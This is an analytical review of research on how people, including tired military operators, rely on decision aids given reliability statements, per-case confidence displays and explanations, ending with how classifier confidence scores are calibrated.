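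Task difficulty makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. People can tell their right answers from their wrong ones more easily on an easy task, so a harder task can lower metacognitive sensitivity without affecting self-monitoring. *Segregated Co-activation Patterns in the Emergence of Decision Confidence During Visual Perception* explains a common remedy, dividing meta-d′ by d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which someone who made full use of the available evidence would give the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.5 means that half of that information is lost.

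Boardman and colleagues noted that none of the studies they reviewed had corrected for task performance or for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. The Navy study did not use the ratio either. A general shift in ratings affects the type-2 area less than it affects a correlation, but with five primary targets per session, each operator made only about four correct marks from which to calculate the area.

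Häusser and colleagues found that sleep-deprived students gave more weight to advice on flight distances. They had based their expectations partly on earlier evidence that confidence falls along with performance. People who know they are doing badly have a reason to consult someone else. The Navy operators had less reason to do so, because their search results and their confidence in real targets held steady and they trusted the aid less, but they still accepted as many valid cues as before.

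The Swedish project behind the 182-person experiment includes a second experiment with 300 people, some of them limited to four hours of sleep. The project's summary, *Too tired to know?*, lists measures of confidence, accuracy and whether people change their behaviour when they notice that they are impaired. An operator who doubts an answer still has to check it again, and existing studies of confidence after sleep loss have seldom measured whether people do.

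## Telling soldiers and cadets how reliable an aid is

The simplest way to help operators judge a machine is to tell them beforehand how reliable it is. The statement can be a figure, such as "correct 80% of the time", or a description, such as "extensively tested". Operators then don't have to work out the aid's reliability from experience, which people do slowly and imperfectly. However, the statement describes only the aid's general reliability, unlike a confidence value, which changes with each recommendation. A Canadian defence project and a study at the US Military Academy at West Point tested such statements on friend-or-foe decisions. Neither deprived participants of sleep or tired them with long work, so the results show the effect of reliability information but not how fatigue might change it.

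### A rifle-mounted aid that recognises only friends

In *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) summarises the Canadian project, which studied an identification aid for infantry. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal towards a target. If the target is a friendly soldier with a working transponder on the helmet, the transponder replies and the aid reports a friend. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder is missing or broken. A missing reply is as ambiguous for the soldier as it was for the Patriot battery in Kuwait and the cruiser in the Red Sea.

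If soldiers treat "unknown" as a recommendation to regard the target as an enemy, the recommendation's reliability is the share of "unknown" targets that are enemies. That share depends on who is in the area as well as on the equipment. In a street full of civilians, "unknown" would be a poor sign of an enemy even if every transponder worked.

In the first experiment, published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used signal detection theory to measure how much people relied on the aid. A hit meant shooting an enemy, and a false alarm meant shooting a friend. The researchers calculated the best cut-off for each aid from the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, then compared it with the one participants used. People who fired more readily than they would have at the best cut-off relied on "unknown" too much, and people who fired less readily relied on it too little.

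In the standard model, the best cut-off is:

c = (1/d′) × ln[k × (1 − R)/R]

Here R is the reliability of "unknown", ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the harm of shooting a friend divided by the harm of failing to shoot an enemy. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, for a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 who treats the two errors as equally harmful (k = 1).

| 100 "unknown" targets | Share the soldier believes are enemies | c | Enemies shot | Friends shot | Right decisions |
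|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 enemies, 20 friends | 50% | 0.00 | 62 | 5 | 77 |
| 80 enemies, 20 friends | 80% | −0.92 | 76 | 11 | 85 |
| 60 enemies, 40 friends | 80% | −0.92 | 57 | 23 | 74 |
| 60 enemies, 40 friends | 60% | −0.27 | 51 | 13 | 78 |

Knowing the true figure leads to more right decisions in both settings. When 60 of the targets are enemies, a soldier who believes the figure is 80% makes only four fewer right decisions than one who knows the truth, but shoots 23 friends instead of 13. An overall accuracy score would barely reflect those ten additional friends shot.

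However, an accurate figure can lead a soldier to shoot more friends. When 80 of the targets are enemies, a soldier who knows this shoots more than twice as many friends as one who assumes even odds. If shooting a friend is four times as harmful as sparing an enemy, the best cut-off returns to zero, and the soldier who assumes even odds does better. Soldiers who are given a reliability figure therefore also need guidance on how to weigh the two errors.

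The soldier's d′ is the same in every row because the reliability figure adds no evidence about any particular target. In theory, a general statement about an aid's reliability can improve response bias but not discrimination.

### Reliance improved when people knew the figure

The first experiment supports the prediction about response bias. Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability themselves, but Bryant reports that telling them the true reliability led them to trust and rely on the aid appropriately. He does not report that this made them better at distinguishing enemies from friends.

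Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated, and Bryant suggests that belief influences reliance through trust. If trust was the only link and its correlations with belief and reliance were both 0.5, belief and reliance would correlate at just 0.25. People may also report trusting an aid because they have been relying on it, so the correlations don't show which came first. The effect of telling participants the aid's reliability is better evidence of cause, because the researchers supplied that information.

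A second experiment tested whether differences between simulated aids and real prototypes matter. How the aid was activated and the form of its response affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance on it. A designer who used trust questionnaires to predict behaviour would have expected differences that mostly did not occur.

The third experiment, which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson published in full in 2011, compared ways of showing the reliability figure on the aid itself. The team had proposed three displays: a graphic that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell, a continuous proportion, and a proportion divided into segments. The experiment tested the first two. It also compared showing reliability and the identification together (an integrated display) with showing them separately.

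The integrated display led to more appropriate reliance, and the dimming graphic increased discrimination. The effect on reliance is easy to understand, since an integrated display makes the reliability hard to overlook when reading the identification. The gain in discrimination is more surprising. People may be able to take in a dimming graphic at a glance, which would leave more time to look at the target, but Bryant's summary includes no test of this. The study compared display formats with each other, so it does not show how much either would improve on a reliability figure that soldiers heard once in a briefing.

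In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers took part in live-fire exercises with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects, but neither changed how many enemy targets the soldiers missed.

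### Warnings that are harder to use

A general warning is less useful if the soldier has to work out what it implies. Blue-force tracking, which the Canadian project also considered, shows soldiers where friendly troops are, but its position data can be out of date. If they are ten seconds old, a friend walking at a normal pace may be about 14 metres from the displayed position. A soldier who knows only the length of the delay still has to judge how often that distance would make a friend look like an enemy, which a reliability figure would show directly.

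Briefings about the threat can also change how readily people see an enemy. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the people they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. Before each set of 12 encounters they read a short text, and the researchers varied whether it described a general threat. Reservists who expected a threat judged more people to be hostile. They also mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies somewhat more often, though this effect was marginal, and they did not correctly identify significantly more of the real enemies. Reservists did identify a larger share of the real enemies when those people showed stronger signs of hostility.

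In the model behind that experiment, fatigue and fear affect how much evidence a soldier needs before acting. The model does not predict whether fatigue raises or lowers that threshold. The experiment varied expectations and evidence but not fatigue, so it could not show which it does.

Knowing that an "unknown" target may well be a friend is useful only if the soldier can look for other signs of identity. In another experiment that Bryant summarises, participants shot more friends when friendly soldiers could have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. So in a coalition whose members wear unfamiliar equipment, an accurate warning about the aid could make soldiers more doubtful without helping them decide whether to shoot.

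### An adviser described as tested or still in testing

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested a verbal description of reliability in a May 2025 survey of 236 West Point cadets, who will become US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn reported the full 2022 survey in *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024).

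Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They first had five practice trials with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier trials they could see enough to work out the right answer, but in the harder ones a feature might be completely hidden.

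After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested and trained. They could then keep or change their answer. In one of the nine experimental conditions, the adviser could not be reached, so the first answer was final.

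| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed their answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
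| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of easier trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The description had almost no effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues tested its effect within each sample separately. In a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent, the effect was 3.6 percentage points larger for cadets than for the public, with a standard error of about 1.4. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although that is less certain because the same people gave repeated answers.

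The size of the effect is also uncertain. The article's summary tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%. These rates are about twice those in its main comparison, and the article does not explain why. The contrast between the two descriptions is more dependable than any single percentage.

Civilians in general do respond to such descriptions. In the full sample of 9,000, people of all ages and levels of education were significantly more likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The 702 young people may differ from the rest of the public, or there may have been too few of them to reveal a small effect.

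### Heeding the label did not make anyone more accurate

The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so an "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as one still in testing. A participant who gave more weight to the tested adviser could expect to follow more of its recommendations, both correct and wrong. The cadets' switching shows that they responded to reliability information, but not that they could tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, because the label didn't indicate which were correct.

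Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the label as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the experiment, it usually makes sense to give more weight to a system that has passed extensive tests, but only if the tests matched the conditions of use. Maven's loss of accuracy in snow shows how much those conditions can matter.

An experiment on how well people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones would need advisers whose descriptions matched their real accuracy. It would also need to measure, for each description, how often people accepted each kind of recommendation.

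### How many chances people had to follow wrong advice

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the denominator includes trials on which the advice was correct. The 236 cadets each completed five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier trials should have included AI advice. The table of results is based on 516 trials, close to that total, and only about half of them included wrong advice.

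To deal with this, Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the easier trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The model predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Both rates are about twice the earlier ones, as expected from the change in denominator. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.81.

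Even the model's figures include trials on which people's first answer was already wrong, so wrong advice could not mislead them. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, cadets would have been right at first in 77% of the trials with wrong advice and the public in 52%. Counting only those trials, wrong advice would have misled cadets about 11% of the time and the public about 35%. This estimate is rough, because practice had no time limit, but it suggests that the cadets' advantage was larger than the reported percentages imply.

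The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. That would mean cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is implausible for people who could usually do the task. The researchers defined following advice as switching to the recommended answer, which probably explains the high count. They seem to have counted as rejections the cases in which a cadet answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer.

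If so, the similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are very weak evidence about disuse, because nearly half of all trials would fall into this category in any group that seldom changed its answers. The same problem affects the article's conclusion that rejecting correct advice was much more common than following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. A better comparison would include only trials on which the person and the adviser disagreed, as Berger and colleagues did when they pooled ten datasets.

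### Whether military education explains the difference

Cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice on a task with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. A cadet who has matched the wings and tail to the guide has evidence against a wrong recommendation.

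The statistical model adjusts for practice score, but that score comes from only five trials, and luck alone would produce roughly three-quarters of the variance in the public's scores. Adjusting for such a noisy measure removes only part of the difference in skill, so skill could still explain much of the cadets' advantage.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. Cadets did know more about AI, scoring 0.41 on an index of AI background against 0.25 for the public. But people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for which sample they belonged to. The full 2022 survey had found a more complicated relationship, resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

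The two samples were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became widely familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about people's first answers, but their willingness to change them for an "AI algorithm" could have shifted in that time. The cadets were also mostly men (72%, against 43% of the public), came from one institution and earned a little course credit. Only 45% of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey.

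The two samples had almost the same average score for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so general attitudes do not explain the gap. They differed more on particular beliefs. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Cadets were nevertheless more likely to consider AI beneficial. A single trust score combines belief in a technology's benefits with belief in its accuracy, although the two are separate.

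### Training as a remedy

A direct test of training would randomly assign people to receive it or not, then compare how the two groups handle correct and incorrect recommendations. The West Point study had no group of untrained cadets. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* proposes such work as a research agenda. It lists continuous operations and sleep deprivation among the main factors in past friendly-fire incidents, and argues that soldiers need to practise countering false expectations as well as recognising vehicles and uniforms.

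In the Berlin experiment already described, almost half of the daytime group followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid despite a warning to check its diagnoses. Students in a later experiment who had already seen the aid fail seldom did so. Training that includes realistic failures may therefore reduce such errors more than a lecture on an aid's limits, and it also gives operators practice in finding the evidence against a bad recommendation.

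A reassuring description could even make people less likely to check an aid's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If people check less because an aid has worked well, hearing that it is extensively tested might have the same effect before they have used it. The West Point survey did not record checking, so it cannot show whether this happened.

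The closest evidence on tired people comes from the students who estimated flight distances after a night without sleep. The ranks of their two human advisers indicated how reliable each was in general. Tired students still gave the better adviser more weight, but they distinguished less between the two than rested students did. The ranks also stayed visible throughout the task, whereas an operator told a reliability figure at the start of a night watch would have to remember it for hours.

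## Displays whose stated confidence changes from case to case

If the screen shows a new confidence value beside each recommendation, the operator has no figure to remember. Unlike an overall reliability figure, such a value is evidence about the current case, so in theory it can improve discrimination as well as response bias. A 2006 experiment found that these values helped pilots and a 2024 experiment found that they did not help students, but neither experiment varied fatigue.

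### Pilots with an aid for icing

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, meaning it loses lift and drops. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

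In Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, pilots did worse with wrong advice than with no aid, especially when the display gave commands instead of showing the icing status.

In the 2006 experiment, the pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, add that these pilots were less prone to automation bias. The aid was right on 89% of trials when it showed high confidence and on 25% when it showed low confidence.

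Pilots commonly reported that they rejected all low-confidence advice. Doing so avoided most of the aid's errors, but it also meant rejecting the quarter of low-confidence recommendations that were correct. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 15 pilots. However, the participants were experienced professionals, and stalls are a more direct measure of safety than trust ratings.

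### Students choosing drones

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft ran the 2024 experiment with 131 students at the University of Western Australia. On each of 200 missions, a student chose the better of two unmanned vehicles by comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could alter the scores. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

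Students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and the screen showed everything they needed to check the recommendation. They learned the right answer after each mission. In practice missions without the aid, they chose correctly 83% of the time.

For 67 of the students, the screen labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct, and both figures were accurate. In every 100 missions, 5 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 20 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were wrong. The other 64 students saw no labels.

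| | No labels | Labels, all missions | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Incorrect recommendations rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time to reach a right decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

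The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, in their trust in the aid or in how usable they found it. But the students did read the labels. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted more recommendations of both kinds, decided 1.7 seconds faster and found the work slightly easier. Discrimination was about the same with either label.

The students adjusted to the labels in the right direction, but not by enough. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula for the best cut-off gives a c of about −0.22 for somewhat confident recommendations and −1.22 for highly confident ones. The students almost exactly matched the first value but were much too reluctant to accept highly confident recommendations. The group averages imply that they chose correctly in about 82% of the somewhat confident missions, compared with 60% if they had accepted every recommendation.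 In the highly confident missions, they chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less often than if they had accepted every recommendation. That caution would make sense only if wrongly accepting a recommendation did more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

### How much each display could have helped

The experiments probably had opposite results mainly because low confidence meant something different in each. Suppose an operator has two possible responses and no evidence except the aid. A recommendation that is right 60% of the time is worth accepting, so the students' labels would not have changed this operator's decisions. A recommendation that is right 25% of the time is worth rejecting, because the other response is right 75% of the time.

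Operators who have evidence of their own can use either display to adjust their cut-off. The table shows the highest number of correct decisions they could make in 100 cases if high and low confidence are equally common and both types of error count the same. The equal split is an assumption for the icing aid, which also showed variable confidence on some trials.

| Operator's own evidence | Students' aid, overall figure only | Students' aid, with labels | Icing aid, overall figure only | Icing aid, with confidence |
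|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d′ = 0) | 75 | 75 | 57 | 82 |
| Weak (d′ = 1) | 78 | 80 | 70 | 83 |
| Fairly strong (d′ = 2) | 87 | 89 | 84 | 90 |

The students had a d′ of about 2, so using the labels perfectly would have given them only about 1.5 more correct decisions per 100. Their d′ over all missions would have risen by about 0.17, while the standard error of the difference between the two groups was about 0.15. The experiment was therefore too small to distinguish perfect use of the labels from no benefit. It shows that labels of 90% and 60% add little for people who can already do the task, but it is weak evidence against confidence displays in general.

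Pilots could also correct a mistake, whereas the students had only one choice per mission. A pilot who chooses the wrong response to ice can feel that the aircraft is not recovering and try something else, and a low confidence reading is a reason to be ready to do so. The pilots shown updated confidence reversed their first response more often, which may explain part of the reduction in stalls.

Time pressure may matter too. The students used less than half of the time allowed and had nothing else to do, whereas the pilots had to fly the aircraft. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people rely more on confidence information when another task leaves them less time to check, and note that graded alarms helped in experiments with a second task. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same confidence display to busy and unhurried people in the drone task.

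The format of the display seems less important. In two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that gave its own answer and showed how sure it was. The researchers tried showing the aid's confidence as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, and as a percentage, but none of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

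### Accepting in proportion to confidence

People who can't check a recommendation may treat the confidence figure as the share of recommendations to accept. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, an aid displayed its confidence that an enemy target was present, as a number and a coloured bar, and the student decided whether there was one. The display was accurate, since targets were present in 75% of the images given a confidence of 75%, 50% of those given 50%, and 25% of those given 25%.

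With sharp images, the students reported a target on 77% of trials at the highest confidence level, 52% at the middle level and 34% at the lowest. Spain and Bliss describe this as calibrated compliance. False alarms also rose with confidence, from 26% of the images without targets at the lowest level to 63% at the highest, compared with 36% when students had no aid. Their averages imply a d′ of about 0.9 at 25% confidence and 0.6 at the other two levels, so high confidence made students more likely to report a target but no better at telling whether one was there.

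The same averages imply that students were right on about 70% of trials at both 75% and 25% stated confidence. They would have been right on 75% if they had always reported a target at 75% and never at 25%. Because they had so little evidence of their own, they lost accuracy by giving different answers to images with the same stated confidence.

Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was an obsolete one. The description made no difference when the images were sharp. When the images were poor, students accepted more of the "expert" aid's recommendations at 50% and 75% confidence, although the figures meant the same for both aids. At 50%, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 68% of the images that had none, compared with 58% for students with the "obsolete" aid. So a briefing about a system can still influence operators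 when the screen shows an accurate confidence figure for each case.

### Explaining a recommendation

A display can also show how the machine reached its answer, which researchers call *transparency*. In the 2024 experiment, each student completed half of the missions with a fuller explanation of the aid's reasoning. Bar charts showed how the aid had scored each vehicle, which conditions it had taken into account and how much each condition had added to or subtracted from the score. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. The student could compare the chart with the map instead of repeating the whole calculation.

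The researchers put harmless errors in the chart in 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that students could not simply reject a recommendation whenever they found a mistake.

The explanation raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and cut the time taken for correct decisions from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds. It also reduced workload and increased trust. But nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from students accepting more of the correct recommendations, 91% instead of 86%. They rejected 72% of the incorrect ones without the explanation and 73% with it. Out of 100 recommendations, students with the explanation accepted about four more correct ones, but they still accepted about seven of the 25 incorrect ones. This is a useful improvement for planning missions, but it offers little protection to a crew whose worst mistake would be accepting a false target.

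Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the labels and explanations to reinforce each other, with low confidence prompting students to study the charts, but they found no sign of this. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more explanation made people worse at rejecting incorrect advice. An explanation lets people check a recommendation, but it may also make the recommendation look more convincing to those who don't check.

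Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, returned to the drone task in two studies with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Explanations this time shortened decisions but did not improve accuracy. The first study had 73 students, which gave it a 95% probability of detecting an effect as large as those in the group's earlier work, so chance does not explain the missing benefit very well. When the researchers pooled all their experiments on this task, results were still better with explanations for accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

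In part of the 2025 experiment, students chose on each mission whether to see the fuller explanation. They asked for it 41% of the time, more often for missions they found difficult but no more often for those marked high risk. Having the choice did not improve their use of the aid. They passed up the explanation more than half the time even though they had not been deliberately tired out and looking at it took little effort, so relying on tired operators to request one seems unpromising.

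### Confidence and explanations in ship and aircraft navigation

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested explanations and confidence estimates separately in a simulated ship-collision task. An aid recommended a left or right turn and was correct in 28 of the 32 scenarios that needed one. Participants had eight seconds to act on its advice. In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other.

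These students followed the aid more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study, who followed only 71% of the recommendations from an aid that was 87% reliable. The earlier participants were especially reluctant to turn left when the rule favoured turning right. However, Pharmer and colleagues had also changed the aid to take the rule into account, so some of the improvement may have come from recommendations that people found easier to accept, and not from the explanation.

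In the second experiment, half of the participants saw a confidence estimate beside each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. The estimate reflected the difficulty of the scenario, which participants could probably judge in part from the positions and courses of the ships, so it may have added little new information. That cannot explain the result of the 2024 drone experiment, where the researchers assigned the labels at random among the correct recommendations and among the incorrect ones, so the labels contained information that students could not get from the difficulty of the mission.

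Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a different approach with 32 professional pilots, using emergency diversions to another airport as the task. Depending on the version, the system recommended up to three airports, continuously showed limitations such as a wet runway, did both, or did neither. The continuous hints appeared during normal flight, before the pilot had a decision to make.

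Continuous support led the pilots to think more about factors that the system did not cover. They also decided faster when the system combined this support with recommendations. Zhang and colleagues argue that a recommendation alone encourages people to reason backwards from the machine's answer, while early hints help them form their own view first. An operator could then compare that view with the recommendation. The experiment did not test whether the advantage remains after a night without sleep.

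### Effects on people's own confidence

Later studies of medical and other decision aids also suggest that a machine's confidence influences people in ways that do not always make them more accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that low AI confidence made people trust and agree with the system less and take longer over their diagnoses. High confidence slightly increased trust but slightly reduced performance. The researchers think people relied too much on the more confident recommendations, much as the students in the drone study let more errors through under the "highly confident" label.

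Showing operators how certain the machine is can also change their confidence in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared 208 people who saw an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI.

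An operator's rating that partly repeats the machine's is less useful to a commander than an independent one. If a sonar operator marks an object as a probable threat with high confidence because the machine did, the two ratings contain less information than they appear to.

People's own confidence also affects whether they take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of initial confidence reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Explanations made participants more confident, but no more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of 16 people, when the AI gave no explanation, less confident participants accepted more of its advice. The correlation was −0.67, but with so few people the 95% confidence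 interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.26.

Tired operators' confidence may be a poorer guide to whether they are right. The Navy sonar operators became more confident in their false alarms over a night awake. If people resist correction in proportion to their confidence, a tired operator may reject a correct recommendation that contradicts one of these false alarms.

Evidence from everyday work is mostly about trust. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool to plan their working hours. Some saw a single estimate of their earnings, and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one. The range increased trust, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust by making the tool's errors more visible. Hedged wording, which described what a driver would earn "on average", made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when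 they trusted it little. The study did not measure whether drivers could tell good recommendations from bad ones, so it is unclear whether their greater willingness to rely on the tool was an improvement.

### Confidence displays for tired operators

No published experiment appears to have varied both fatigue and an uncertainty display, although an unpublished military study may exist. The aid in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* never showed its confidence, and the studies that showed pilots and students a changing confidence value did not deliberately keep them awake. Whether such a display helps a tired operator must therefore be inferred from separate findings on fatigue and on displays.

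One argument for these displays is that they save the operator from having to learn the aid's reliability from experience. They can also help an operator who can't check everything focus on the doubtful cases. This would matter more on a busy watch than in the Berlin control room, where sleep-deprived students had time to check nearly everything.

The display can also help more when the operator's own evidence is weaker. In the earlier calculation, lowering the operator's d′ from 2 to 1 raises the greatest possible benefit of the students' labels from about 1.5 to 2.6 extra correct decisions per 100, and that of the icing aid from about 5.5 to 13.6. If fatigue makes an operator worse at reading a radar or sonar screen, an accurate confidence value can make up for part of that loss, provided the operator still uses the value well.

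There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. A low confidence value is useful mainly because it prompts the operator to check, and the students in the drone study took longer and reported more workload when the aid was less confident. A tired operator may prefer an effortless rule, such as the pilots' habit of rejecting all low-confidence advice. That rule works when low-confidence advice is right 25% of the time. But when the advice is right 60% of the time, an operator with no other evidence who rejects it will be right 40 times in 100 instead of 60.

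High confidence is dangerous in a different way, because it gives a tired operator an excuse not to check. Even in the 2024 experiment, students rejected only 64% of the incorrect recommendations that the aid labelled highly confident. A sleepy operator who stopped checking such recommendations would miss every error among them, and the display would give no warning. How often recommendations labelled highly confident are wrong depends on how well the software calculates its confidence.

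Research on tired people's judgement gives these doubts some support. According to *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a 2022 review, tired people tend to value short-term rewards over long-term ones, as in a gambling task that volunteers performed after 49 hours awake. An operator who wants to be finished with a case might likewise act on a middling confidence value instead of checking. The comparison is loose, though, because people in the gambling task had to discover the odds from their wins and losses, whereas an operator can read them on the display.

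The flight-distance experiment by Häusser and colleagues is closer to a display that changes from case to case, because the sleep-deprived students could see how good each adviser was. They still used that information, but apparently less than rested students did. However, the information described each adviser in general, not each estimate.

A direct test would compare tired and rested operators with and without the display, and record what they checked as well as what they accepted. It would also need enough errors at both high and low confidence to measure discrimination. The number of people needed would depend largely on the aid. Given the spread of d′ in the 2024 experiment, researchers would need about 400 rested people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even perfect use of the 90% and 60% labels. With confidence values as informative as those of the icing aid, about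 40 in each group would be enough. Showing that fatigue halves the benefit would take about eight times as many people in each group, unless the researchers tested the same people both rested and tired.

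## How a machine's confidence score is calibrated

A display that shows 90% is useful only if the machine is right in about 90% of such cases. In the drone and radar experiments, the researchers could make the displayed figures accurate because they controlled when the aid was wrong. Engineers building a real system have to estimate its confidence from test data. Much of the research on this problem concerns machines alone. The experiments on people varied the machine's stated confidence or its relation to the person's own confidence, but not fatigue.

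### From raw outputs to a percentage

Consider a hypothetical classifier that sorts images of vehicles into armoured vehicles, trucks and cars. For each image it calculates one raw output per class. A raw output can be any number, and a larger one means that the image fits the class better. Suppose an image produces 4 for armoured vehicle, 2 for truck and 1 for car. The software converts these into percentages with the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each output and divides by the total:

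probability of class k = exp(output k) / [exp(output 1) + exp(output 2) + exp(output 3)]

The three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this total gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the screen shows "armoured vehicle, 84%".

This calculation does not ensure that 84% of such images really show armoured vehicles. During training, a network's score improves as it gives more probability to the right class. Once it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can still improve its score by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were usually overconfident, although older and smaller ones had not been. In one training run, errors on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

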